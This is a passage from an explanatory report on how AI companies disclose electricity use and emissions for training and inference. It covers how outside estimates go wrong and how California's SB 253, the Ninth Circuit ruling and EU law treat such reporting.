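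| Boundary | Running the model and making the hardware | Not stated | Training, running the model and making the hardware | Electricity for training |
| Average or median | Median | Average | Neither (fixed length) | Neither (a total) |
| Electricity given | Yes | Yes | No | GPU-hours only |
| Electricity emissions | Market-based | None given | Location-based | Both |
| Basis for checking | Detailed published method | None | Review by two consultancies | GPU-hours and chip power |
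| Use to a customer | Rough check on chat use | Rough check on chat use | Emissions from one assistant's replies | Starting point for a share of training |

OpenAI's figure comes from one line in a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, compares it with Google's 0.24 and an Epoch AI estimate of roughly 0.3 for a typical query to GPT-4o, and concludes that an ordinary answer uses about a third of a watt-hour. The three figures are less comparable than they look, because Google's is a median, OpenAI's is an average, and Epoch AI estimated its figure from outside. Altman doesn't say whether the 0.34 includes idle machines and cooling, or which models it averages over.

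A customer can at least multiply an average by its number of prompts to estimate its total energy use, but doing the same with a median like Google's isn't safe. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) addresses this problem with a model called SULLEE, which draws each prompt's energy from a distribution instead of using a typical value, so that the few very heavy prompts count toward an institution's total.

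OpenAI's average of 0.34 watt-hours per query accounts for little of AI's electricity use. At 2.5 billion queries a day, it comes to 0.31 TWh a year, about as much as the estimate for training Grok 4 once and 0.2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The average may still be right, because those data centres also train models, generate video and run agents, but this makes a chat figure a poor basis for estimating the industry's footprint.

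Meta's training totals are easier to use because Meta publishes the GPU-hours behind them. From those hours, one can tell that the total for Llama 3.3 probably belongs to three other models. An outside reviewer would most likely have caught the mistake, but others used the unreviewed figure in their own estimates.

### Mistral's life-cycle assessment

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) is the most complete disclosure of the four. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the assessment for Mistral, with support from ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. The assessment covers greenhouse gases, water and the depletion of scarce materials, expressed as an equivalent weight of the metal antimony. Mistral used location-based electricity emissions, so clean-power certificates don't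 lower the result.

The assessment gives totals for one model, Mistral Large 2, and a footprint for a 400-token reply from the company's assistant, Le Chat. Both include a share of server manufacturing, and the footprint for the reply excludes the user's own device.

The totals are hard to interpret. Mistral AI describes them as the footprint of "training" Large 2, but "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage". Mistral released the model in July 2024, so it had been public for only about six months. Mistral's breakdown also combines training and inference into one category, which accounts for 85.5% of the emissions, 91% of the water and 29% of the materials. The software developer Simon Willison found the lack of separate figures frustrating, because people most often ask about the split between the two.

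Mistral's other figures make it possible to partly separate the two. Dividing each total by the matching figure for one reply gives the maximum number of replies the total could include.

| Impact | Total | One reply | Most replies the total allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes of CO2e | 1.14 grams | 17.9 billion |
| Water | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 millilitres | 6.2 billion |
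| Materials | 660 kg of antimony equivalent | 0.16 milligrams | 4.1 billion |

The materials row limits the number of replies to 4.1 billion, even if all 660 kg came from answering users. At 1.14 grams each, those replies would have emitted 4,700 tonnes, or 23% of the total. At least 15,700 tonnes therefore came from training and the hardware behind it. This assumes that a Le Chat reply is typical of all the use that the totals cover, which is uncertain because businesses also run Mistral's models in other ways.

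The limit matters to a customer because 4.1 billion replies contain only about 1.65 trillion tokens of output. Dividing training's 15,700 tonnes among those tokens gives 9.5 kg per million, more than three times the 2.85 kg from running the model. Anyone who took the 1.14 grams as the full footprint of a reply in January 2025 would have missed most of it. Later use will have reduced training's share, but Mistral hasn't published by how much.

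Mistral thinks users and policymakers need to know the impacts of training a model, the impacts of each use, and the ratio of inference to the whole life cycle. The ratio would show how much of a model's footprint comes from its use. Mistral suggests that reporting the first two could become mandatory, while companies could keep the ratio internal or choose to publish it.

A bigger practical problem is that the text contains no electricity figure. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity, the reply would have used 2.9 watt-hours on the running example's grid, which emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 20 watt-hours on the French grid. A customer therefore can't tell whether Mistral's model is inefficient or its electricity is carbon-intensive, or work out what the same reply would emit on another grid.

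The outside review makes these figures more credible than those in a blog post, but it can't make up for missing data. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* acknowledges that hardware accounts for a significant share of the footprint and that little information is available about how it is made. Carbone 4 asks Nvidia and other companies in the GPU supply chain to publish more. Mistral calls the study a first approximation and had to estimate the footprint of manufacturing its GPUs.

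### Company totals with no line for AI

The large cloud companies publish annual emissions for their whole business. *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that Google's rose by 16% in 2025. Amazon's rose by slightly more, and Axios' *Amazon's AI expansion drives emissions to record high* (2026) attributes most of the growth to a 34% increase in electricity and a 20% increase from manufacturing supply chains. Amazon also disclosed for the first time that its data centres withdrew 2.48 billion gallons of water (about 9.4 billion litres). Some of it went back to local communities, so the figure overstates consumption.

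These totals cover a wide range of emissions, but they can't be used to calculate emissions per unit of AI use. Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who studies data-centre energy, told Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026) that most or all of the industry's reports have "no line item for AI". The increases in the totals are consistent with a large effect from AI, and Google's chief sustainability officer, Kate Brandt, blames the pace of AI construction. But the totals also include shopping deliveries, offices, video streaming and ordinary cloud storage. They therefore give only an upper limit on a company's AI emissions, and a limit of millions of tonnes is not very useful.

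Some figures in these reports are estimates of avoided emissions, not measurements. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* estimates that efficient hardware and software and clean-power purchases avoided over 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, and that its footprint would otherwise have been five times as large. This implies an actual footprint of about 14.5 million tonnes. The actual footprint comes from Google's accounts, but the avoided emissions depend on Google's view of what it would have built and bought without these measures. Any company's estimated savings would be larger if it assumed a less efficient alternative.

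### What OpenAI and Anthropic have filed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published less about their environmental footprint than the cloud companies they rent from. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reported in August that neither had disclosed its emissions, made a net-zero pledge or issued a sustainability report. Both were preparing for California's reporting deadline of 10 November 2026. Anthropic was working with Watershed, a carbon-accounting company, to measure its footprint, and OpenAI was coordinating with its data-centre partners.

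What they filed is not widely known. Six days after the deadline, Marketplace reported that it applied to the big AI companies and that there had been no carbon report from OpenAI or Anthropic until then. It gave no figure for either company.

Their filings may not reveal much anyway. This year's reports cover only Scopes 1 and 2, and Raimonde and Maxwell point out that companies that rent their computing could classify the resulting emissions as Scope 3. As under the GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard, a developer that rents all its servers could then report little more than the emissions from its offices.

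Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement for its stock-market listing, discusses energy as a business risk. According to Joshi (2026), in *BRIEFING*, the company lists volatile fossil-fuel prices and competition for gas among its risks, treats renewables as too expensive, and warns that climate change may raise its operating costs. Joshi, a climate writer who is very critical of Anthropic, adds that it has never disclosed any energy or emissions data. Worland (2026), in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*, likewise writes that the company relies on gas for its planned data centres but says little about the climate implications.

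Outsiders can make rough estimates of emissions from spending on equipment. Anthropic agreed in November to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, which Joshi expects to emit about 6 million tonnes a year. That estimate is reasonable if the generators are used heavily. Running without a break, they would produce 14.9 TWh a year and, at 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, emit 7.4 million tonnes, so Joshi's figure implies running at about 80% of capacity. If Anthropic used them mainly as backup, their emissions would be far lower.

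Another estimate in the briefing is much weaker. An analyst calculated from Anthropic's payments to SpaceX that one data-centre site in Memphis, powered by gas turbines, serves half of all queries to Anthropic's models. Payments show roughly how much computing a company rents, but not whether it uses that computing for customers' queries, training or experiments.

### How much goes unreported

The lack of disclosure extends well beyond two companies. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), which assessed language models for use by German public bodies, scored how well developers document their models. Computing and energy was the least transparent topic, with a mean score of 11.5%. For 84.6% of the models assessed, developers gave no figure for training energy, and for 79.5% they did not describe how they measured it.

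Developers that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI scored only slightly higher overall than those that hadn't, and their advantage came mostly from better guidance for deployers, not from disclosing energy use. Public bodies choosing between these models had good reason to want energy figures, because the paper estimates that the models' mean energy use differs by a factor of 63.

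In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni and colleagues argued for more openness. Carbone 4 cites the paper as evidence that generative AI's footprint is still not properly scrutinized. *From Cradle to Cloud* also draws on their 2025 work and warns that missing disclosure makes rigorous audits difficult.

That review shows what researchers have been able to do without the developers' data. The reviewers found 82 records in autumn 2025 and, after screening, kept 61 works published between 2019 and 2025. For each one, they recorded which stages of a model's life it covered, which impacts it reported, and whether it measured energy directly or estimated it from hardware specifications, theory or software tools.

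The reviewers found that most studies derive CO2e from coarse proxies and that "life cycle" has no settled meaning in AI research. Some studies that use the term count only training and inference, while others include data collection, buildings and hardware. The reviewers conclude that the results are difficult to compare or add up.

Eighteen of the reviewed works are preprints and three are industry reports or blog-style analyses, which the reviewers included because some contain measurements that exist nowhere else. The reviewers also had to use judgement to sort the studies into stages, since many authors use "training" to cover several stages. These problems could change the counts a little, but not the main finding that most of the evidence concerns electricity for training and inference.

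### Why outside estimates go wrong

Unless a developer discloses what hardware it uses, how well it uses it and where, outsiders have to guess, and their estimates can be far off. In 2019, Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions from developing a Google language model. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that a 2021 paper by David Patterson and colleagues arrived at a figure 88 times lower, using Google's own data on its chips, data centres and electricity. The 2019 estimate had also assumed a much larger search for the model's design than Google ran. Only Google had the information needed to make or check the correction.

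More recent errors come mostly from tests that don't resemble real services. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites a 2026 study by Felipe Oviedo and colleagues, which found that such benchmarks overstate inference energy by 4 to 20 times. The main cause is that they send a model one request at a time instead of in batches. In the earlier example of eight questions in a batch, testing each question separately would give a result five times too high. Benchmarks also omit energy-saving techniques such as caching and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text that the large one then checks.

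The same tests also make an error in the opposite direction. AI Energy Score, a public ranking of open models, processes one request at a time, which raises its figures, but it counts only the electricity of the GPUs and the host processor. Including the rest of the data centre would raise its figures by between 25% and 100%. If the lack of batching makes a result five times too high and the omitted equipment halves it, the result is 2.5 times too high. Adding the omitted equipment without correcting for batching would make it five times too high, so correcting only one error in an outside estimate can make it worse.

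Errors in one estimate can also carry over into another. The white paper calculates its energy ranges for reasoning and agentic models by multiplying Google's chatbot figure, which describes a real service, by a ratio from AI Energy Score. This works only if processing requests one at a time inflates AI Energy Score's results for simple and reasoning models by the same factor.

Jegham and colleagues (2025) estimated that a medium-length Gemini prompt uses 1.6 to 2.2 watt-hours, roughly seven to nine times Google's own median of 0.24. They combined public data on how fast each model responds with a statistical guess at the hardware behind it. Response speed is a poor guide to energy use because a chip that serves many people at once may answer each of them more slowly while using less electricity per answer.

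Part of the gap may come from measuring different things rather than from error. Google's median covers the prompts people typed into its assistant in May 2025, many of which were probably short, while Jegham and colleagues chose a prompt length for their test. Google also counts the small models that answer some of those prompts. Google doesn't publish the length of its median prompt, so nobody can work out how much of the difference comes from the method.

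*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* concludes that public data tends to overstate the footprint of leading models, and that developers would therefore benefit from disclosing more. The overstatement is plausible for the energy used by a simple chat prompt. But the evidence comes from open-weight models and from Google, which has unusually efficient data centres and designs its own chips. A developer running on gas turbines might not look better if it disclosed more. The argument also doesn't extend to training, where outside estimates often leave out experimental runs, or to agents, where a customer may count one request that triggered fifty model calls.

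### How CLEER estimates closed models

The most ambitious attempt to avoid these errors is CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of closed models, which outsiders can use but not inspect. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company co-founded by Sasha Luccioni, released it on 29 September 2026.

Its researchers first ran more than 20 open models on known hardware, varying the batch size, the type of chip and the way the model was spread across chips to imitate real services. The tests comprised over 2,400 runs and 425 million tokens. The researchers then matched each closed model to the open models whose observed performance was most similar, and used the power measured in those tests to estimate a range for the closed model's energy per token.

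CLEER uses a separate procedure for Gemini because Google runs it on its own chips, called TPUs, and outsiders have no accessible tool to measure their energy use. The procedure starts from Google's published figure for chip energy and adjusts it using Gemini's observed speed, the chips' published power ratings and assumptions about how Google deploys them. It repeats the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, to estimate the uncertainty in the result.

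CLEER found that the choice of model can change the energy used for the same task by a factor of more than 30. On average, the larger, more capable versions in a product family used nearly four times as much energy as the lightweight ones. A typical agentic session used 27 times as much as a typical chat with the same model. In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model used more energy, which is further evidence against estimating emissions from spending.

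The researchers also found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. This is compatible with the 33-fold fall in energy per Gemini prompt in a year, because Google's figure follows one product through changes of model, software and hardware. CLEER compares successive models on the same number of tokens, and developers often use efficiency gains to make the next model larger.

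CLEER tests requests in batches, which avoids the worst flaw of earlier benchmarks. It still can't show that a closed model resembles the open ones it is matched with, since two models can answer at the same speed on very different hardware. It is also a poor independent check on developers, because its Gemini estimates start from Google's number and the group calibrates its other estimates against the few existing disclosures. Agreement with those disclosures is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

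The emissions figures need more care than the energy figures. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes on-site gas power at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.45 by default. With the running example's US average of 341 grams and PUE of 1.1, the same computing would emit about 40% as much. Users can change both settings, but a screenshot of the default chart won't show this. The dashboard also gives each model the same number of tokens, so its figures don't include the extra computing used by models that write longer answers.

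The group presents CLEER as a stopgap that better data can replace one model at a time. Its chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, told Heatmap that developers who think the estimates are wrong should prove it with data.

### Which figures can bear a comparison

A customer's estimate can vary widely depending on which published figure it uses. Suppose the bank's 30 trillion tokens are all from short chats, with the same average as earlier of 928 input and 282 output tokens. That makes about 24.8 billion requests, with as much total output as 17.5 billion of Mistral's 400-token replies.

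| Figure the bank applies | Bank's total for running the model (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Google's median prompt, market-based | 740 |
| Google's median prompt, location-based | 2,200 |
| OpenAI's average query, on the US average grid | 2,900 |
| 0.88 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, on the US average grid | 9,000 |
| Mistral's 400-token reply | 20,000 |

The highest total is 27 times the lowest, although the bank's use is the same in every row. This does not mean that Mistral's models pollute 27 times as much as Google's.

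Most of the difference between Google's and Mistral's figures does not come from the models. One reply from Le Chat emits 38 times as much as one median Gemini prompt, but using location-based electricity emissions for both reduces the ratio to about 13. The figures also cover different months. If the energy for a Gemini prompt fell at a steady rate over the year Google measured, it was about three times as high in January 2025, the date of Mistral's totals, as in May. Adjusting for that leaves a ratio of roughly four, which the length of the replies, the size of the models or the local grids could easily explain.

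Readers can't rank OpenAI and Google by their published figures of 0.34 and 0.24 watt-hours per query, because OpenAI's is an average and Google's is a median. Both figures also date from 2025, and at the pace of change Google reported, a year-old figure is a poor guide to the services that companies sell now.

Training totals are also hard to compare. Mistral's figure of at least 15,700 tonnes includes making the hardware, while Meta's 8,930 tonnes for its largest Llama 3.1 model does not. The BLOOM project showed that adding hardware and experiments can multiply a training figure by five, a larger gap than the one between Mistral's figure and Meta's.

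Comparisons are more reliable when one organisation has used one method throughout. The fall in median energy per Gemini prompt is a fair comparison, although the median could also drop because people started asking shorter questions. Meta's location-based totals for its three Llama 3.1 models are comparable. So are a cloud company's totals for successive years, provided it hasn't changed its boundary or relied on new clean-power contracts. CLEER can reasonably rank two of Anthropic's models because it estimates both in the same way, but a ranking of Claude against Gemini combines two methods and is much less reliable.

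Published figures can therefore help the bank choose between a provider's large and small models, but not yet between providers. To compare providers, it would need each one's mean electricity use per million input, output and cached tokens, measured at the same boundary and over the same period.

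## What the law requires companies to report

Providers have little reason to publish comparable figures unless a law makes them. California and the European Union have gone furthest toward requiring this, but neither has a rule that would give the bank an electricity or emissions figure per million tokens.

### California's emissions law

California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, or SB 253, applies to US companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) cites a recent court opinion's estimate that this covers about 1,971 companies. The law does not apply to Mistral AI, which is French, however many Californian customers it has.

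Companies must report Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions every year under the GHG Protocol's rules, and the first reports were due on 10 November 2026. Scope 3 reporting was to start in 2027. The reports are public, and the law requires an outside check of the figures. For the first round, however, the state's Air Resources Board said it would accept figures based on information companies already had. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) puts the maximum fine at $500,000 a year, which is 0.05% of revenue for the smallest company covered. A companion law, SB 261, requires companies with revenue above $500 million to report every two years on their financial risks from climate change.

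The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several Californian business groups sued in 2024. They argued that the laws violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and burdened trade between states. In August 2025, district judge Otis Wright declined to block either law, and the groups appealed.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on 9 November 2026, one day before the first reports were due. The court let the Scope 1 and 2 requirements stand but held that the Scope 3 requirement and SB 261 probably violate the First Amendment. The ruling settles only whether California can enforce the laws while the case continues.

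### Why the court treated Scope 3 differently

US courts give states more room to regulate commercial speech, roughly what a company says in the course of doing business, than other kinds of speech. A rule on commercial speech usually faces "intermediate scrutiny", which requires the state to show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest. Most rules that compel other speech face "strict scrutiny", which requires the state to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less burdensome rule would achieve it.

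Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, classified Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. The court compared the reports to product warnings because "higher emissions may signal a greater risk of diminished returns", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). It accepted that California has a substantial interest in informing investors and in cutting emissions, and credited studies that linked mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting to emissions cuts of 7% to 8%. It rejected the state's argument that the reports would prevent misleading speech, because the record didn't show that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people.

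Scope 3 reports, by contrast, concern what the court called "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain". It held that a company's statements about other companies' emissions are too loosely tied to its own operations and dealings with investors to count as commercial speech, so the court applied strict scrutiny.

Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains why the Scope 3 reporting requirement then failed. A reporting company has to collect Scope 3 data from other companies or estimate it from sources such as industry averages. The court found neither method accurate enough to justify a legal duty when California could rely on voluntary reports or make its own estimates. It also thought Scope 3 emissions affected a company's risks too remotely to matter much to investors. The state had submitted no relevant evidence that Scope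 3 reporting reduces emissions.

The outcome depended heavily on which test the court applied. The business groups had also argued that California should make its own estimates of Scope 1 and 2 emissions, but the court rejected this argument because intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the state to choose the least burdensome method.

The accuracy objection is convincing for companies that buy AI services. A firm like FinCo could report anything from 3.2 to 13.4 tonnes for the same purchase. SB 253 partly allows for this by setting no penalty for Scope 3 errors made in good faith and on a reasonable basis. But a report that is wrong by a factor of three or four is of little use to an investor.

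The objection is much weaker for a developer that rents its computing. Such a developer usually has a few large cloud suppliers, which meter their electricity, and it knows how many GPU-hours it paid for in a training run. The link to investors is also closer than for most Scope 3 emissions, because energy prices affect what the developer pays for computing, and Anthropic lists energy prices among its business risks. The court, however, ruled on the Scope 3 requirement as a whole and had no reason to consider a rule for rented computing alone. A legislature could write such a rule, which would avoid most of the accuracy problem, but judges might still decide that the cloud company's emissions are a third party's conduct.

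### The dissent and the laws' defenders

The third member of the panel, Judge Mark Bennett, would have blocked both laws entirely (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). So none of the judges would have let California enforce Scope 3 reporting for now, and they disagreed only about reporting of companies' own emissions and those from the energy they buy.

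California had argued that companies' voluntary climate reports are not standardised, consistent or verified, and that its disclosure laws "fill that gap", according to White & Case's *California climate disclosure laws*. At least for AI, this answers the court's suggestion that voluntary reporting could replace Scope 3 rules well, because developers' voluntary figures are too inconsistent to compare.

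According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, the state also argued at the January hearing that investors look at emissions because emissions affect prices, insurance and the risk of new regulation. The Chamber objected that value-chain reporting pushes companies to change how their business partners behave, which is much of the purpose of Scope 3.

After the ruling, Ceres, a non-profit that works on climate with investors and companies, reaffirmed its support for the laws. The state attorney general's office also defended them, as did the Environmental Defense Fund, which had filed a brief on California's side.

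### Whether the rest of SB 253 survives

The Ninth Circuit sent one question back to Judge Wright: whether the Scope 3 requirement is "severable", meaning that the rest of SB 253 can operate without it. If it isn't, the court could block the Scope 1 and 2 requirements too, even though the majority found them likely constitutional.

California courts generally ask whether the invalid part of a law is separate from the rest in wording and operation, and whether the legislature would have passed the rest alone. The first two conditions look easy to meet, because Scope 3 has its own start date and companies had to file Scope 1 and 2 reports this year without it. The third is more debatable. Supporters of the bill may have cared most about Scope 3, but a legislature that wanted all three scopes would probably have preferred two to none.

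A side that lost on any point had until about 23 November to ask the wider Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The Dispute Index's timeline, updated that day, listed nothing after the ruling. Both sides can still argue the full case before Judge Wright, and the Chamber has said it will seek permanent injunctions. Morrison Foerster notes that California's legislature may propose a similar law in 2027. According to White & Case, the ruling could restart a separate lawsuit against the two laws.

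US federal securities rules don't require companies to report Scope 3 emissions. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024 that left them out, and stopped defending the rule in court a year later.

### What a developer reports in California

Without Scope 3, the emissions a developer has to report depend on who runs the data center where it trains its models. The table shows how the two companies would report the running example's 10,000 tonnes of training emissions, calculated by the location-based method, if both are large enough for SB 253 to apply.

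| How the developer trains | Developer's Scope 2 (tonnes) | Cloud company's or landlord's Scope 2 (tonnes) | Developer's Scope 3, now blocked (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its own data centre | 10,000 | None | 0 |
| On rented servers | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| In a leased building, both using operational control | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| In a leased building, developer using equity share and landlord operational control | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

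In the second row, the 10,000 tonnes still appear in a public report, but only within the cloud company's total for all its customers, so nobody could trace them to the model from that report. In the last row, only the law's Scope 3 requirement would have covered the training emissions, so the ruling removes them from mandatory reports.

Reporting for running the model follows the same pattern. The software firm and the bank report nothing for the tokens they buy. If the hospital group downloads the model and runs it on its own premises, it reports 4,000 tonnes, provided its revenue is above $1 billion.

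A developer that generates its own power has more to report. If Anthropic operates the gas generators it has agreed to pay for, it will have to include their emissions in its Scope 1 total.

### Energy figures under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market to document the model's energy use, regardless of who owns the computers or where the training took place. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOPs and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

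Annex XI of the Act lists what the developer's technical documentation must contain, including the amount of computing used for training and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A developer that doesn't know the energy figure may estimate it from the amount of computing used. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, while developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $500,000 under SB 253.

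The weakness is that customers never see the figure. The developer has to give the documentation only to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that oversees these models) and national authorities, and only on request. They must protect confidential business information. The Act also requires developers to give information to companies that build the model into their own products, but the required information, listed in Annex XII, doesn't include energy use. The bank therefore has no right under the Act to learn how much energy training used or how much its own tokens use.

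The Act is also unclear about inference. "Energy consumption of the model" could include running it, but the phrase appears in a list about how the developer built the model, which suggests it means training. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes with a form on which developers report training energy in megawatt-hours. For inference, they report only how many FLOPs the model needs for a benchmark task that they describe. That could help an authority compare two models' efficiency, but it doesn't show how much electricity either one uses in service.

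Even for training, two developers could honestly report very different figures. In the running example, the computers used 20 GWh and the whole data centre used 25 GWh. If the final run was 18% of the work, as for Olmo 3, including development would bring the figure to about 140 GWh. The Act lets the Commission set a common method of measurement so that the figures are comparable and verifiable. Without one, each developer chooses a boundary and describes it. Annex XI also omits emissions, water and hardware manufacturing, so to estimate emissions from the energy figure, an authority would still need to know which grid supplied the electricity.

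### Open models and modified models

The Act exempts some open models from both sets of documentation. A model qualifies only if its developer releases it under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, architecture and information on how to use it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it requires very large users to get separate permission. This rules out Meta's Llama licence, which requires permission above 700 million monthly users.

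The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The running example's model would probably exceed that threshold. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and, judging by its emissions, around 21 GWh, close to the example's 20 GWh for computers. The developer would therefore have to document its energy use even if it gave the model away. The exemption mainly benefits developers of smaller open models. Some of them, such as the Allen Institute for AI, already publish more about energy than the Act requires.

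A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for documentation. For the compute used in the modification, the Commission's guidelines set an indicative, non-binding threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOPs for other general-purpose models.

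Few modifications come near the one-third threshold. If emissions are proportional to computing, a company would reach it only by emitting more than about 3,300 tonnes while adapting the base model. The bank's fine-tuning emitted 20 tonnes and the medical software company's 500, so neither would have to document anything. Even Apertus 1.5, a substantial update, used about 22% as much energy in its logged runs as the original's main training. If a different company had made that update, it would probably have stayed below the threshold.

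A company that crosses the threshold by modifying a model documents only its own changes. If it used 10 GWh to train the base model further, its file would list 10 GWh, and the 25 GWh used to train the original would be in the original developer's file. The AI Office could request both files and add the figures. But if the original were a small open model that qualified for the exemption, its developer might have no file, and the modified model's energy figure would omit the energy used to train the original.

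Distillation falls under a different rule because a student model is usually a new model rather than a modified version of the teacher. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, include synthetic data generation in the computing that counts toward the systemic-risk threshold. Including it gives a fuller account than reporting only the student's training, but still leaves out the teacher's training.

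### Data centres and large companies in the EU

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centre owners and operators to report every year to a European database. The requirement covers data centres in the EU whose computers can draw 500 kilowatts or more. The reports include total electricity use, the share that reached the computers, water use, reused heat and renewable energy. The running example's 10-megawatt training run is far above the threshold, so the data centre hosting it would have to report if it were in the EU.

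The reports don't break down electricity use by customer or model. The public can see totals for countries and for the EU, but the Commission keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The database can show whether Ireland's data centres are becoming more efficient, but a deployer can't use it to choose a cloud region.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 went further. As passed, it required data-centre operators to tell each customer every year how much energy was directly attributable to it. This is close to what a developer that rents servers needs for its own accounts, but it wouldn't help the bank unless the developer passed the figure on and divided it by tokens.

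The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive is the EU's nearest equivalent to SB 253. Its standards cover Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions for any company to which climate change is material, so the EU has kept the kind of reporting that the Ninth Circuit blocked. Columbia Law School's *Scope 3 Emissions in Corporate Reporting* (2025) called the measurement of these emissions controversial and unresolved, and the EU has responded to the controversy mainly by requiring fewer companies to report.

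Under amendments adopted in early 2026, the directive applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The original version would have reached many companies with 250 employees. The new thresholds apply to financial years from 2027, with the first reports published in 2028. Groups from outside the EU, such as a US developer, would have to report on emissions for financial years from 2028 if they earn more than €450 million in the EU and have a large enough subsidiary or branch there. They would report under separate standards for foreign groups.

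The amendments also limit what a reporting company can demand from its suppliers. A supplier with up to 1,000 employees may refuse to provide information beyond a voluntary reporting standard. The standard covers company-wide figures, so a small developer could decline to calculate emissions per million tokens for the bank. The bank would then probably use estimates based on spending and industry averages, the kind that troubled the Ninth Circuit.

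### Which law reaches which stage

| Law | Who is answerable | Stages covered | Who sees the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2 | Large US companies that run the computers or generate the power | Training and inference on their own equipment | The public, as company totals |
| SB 253, Scope 3 (blocked) | The same companies, for others in their value chains | Rented training, purchased inference, hardware manufacturing | The public, had it taken effect |
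| EU AI Act | The model's developer, or a company that modifies it heavily | Training, with a benchmark for inference under the voluntary code | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Energy Efficiency Directive | Owners and operators of EU data centres of 500 kilowatts or more | All work done in the building | Authorities, with national and EU totals for the public |
| Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive | Companies above the new size thresholds | Potentially every stage, through the three scopes | The public, as company totals |

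Suppose the developer is a US company that trained the base model on rented servers in Virginia and sells it in Europe. Under California's law, the cloud company reports the 10,000 tonnes within a much larger total, and the developer reports none. The Energy Efficiency Directive doesn't apply to a data center in Virginia. If the bank is European and above the size thresholds, it may include an estimate of its share in its Scope 3 emissions in 2028. Only the developer's AI Act file has to link the 25 GWh to this particular model, and the bank has no right to see that file.

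## Which attribution rules give useful incentives

When a European bank reports 3,000 tonnes of training emissions for 2028, that figure is its share of existing emissions. The bank may also want to know how emissions would change if it bought from another developer or used AI less. It needs a different number for that, and a rule that divides past emissions well can be a poor guide to future ones.

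### Dividing emissions and predicting changes

Attributional accounting assigns existing emissions to companies or products. Consequential accounting estimates how much a decision changes total emissions, wherever the change happens. Gillenwater (2025), in *The differences between allocational and consequential greenhouse gas accounting*, prefers the term "allocational" to "attributional" and sets out how the two methods differ. An attributional account draws a fixed boundary around a company, compares its emissions this year with those of an earlier year, and uses average emission factors. A consequential account compares emissions with the decision to what they would have been in the same year without it, counts only the emissions the decision changes, and uses marginal factors. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the decision, so even a retrospective consequential estimate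 relies partly on a guess.

Brander (2021), in *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of*, describes how Scottish whisky distilleries lowered their reported emissions by burning leftover grain in place of fossil fuel. Farmers had been feeding that grain to livestock, so they bought soy meal instead, and growing more soy contributes to deforestation. Brander adds, in reply to a reader, that reporting all three scopes wouldn't solve this, because the farmers' new feed is not in the distillery's value chain.

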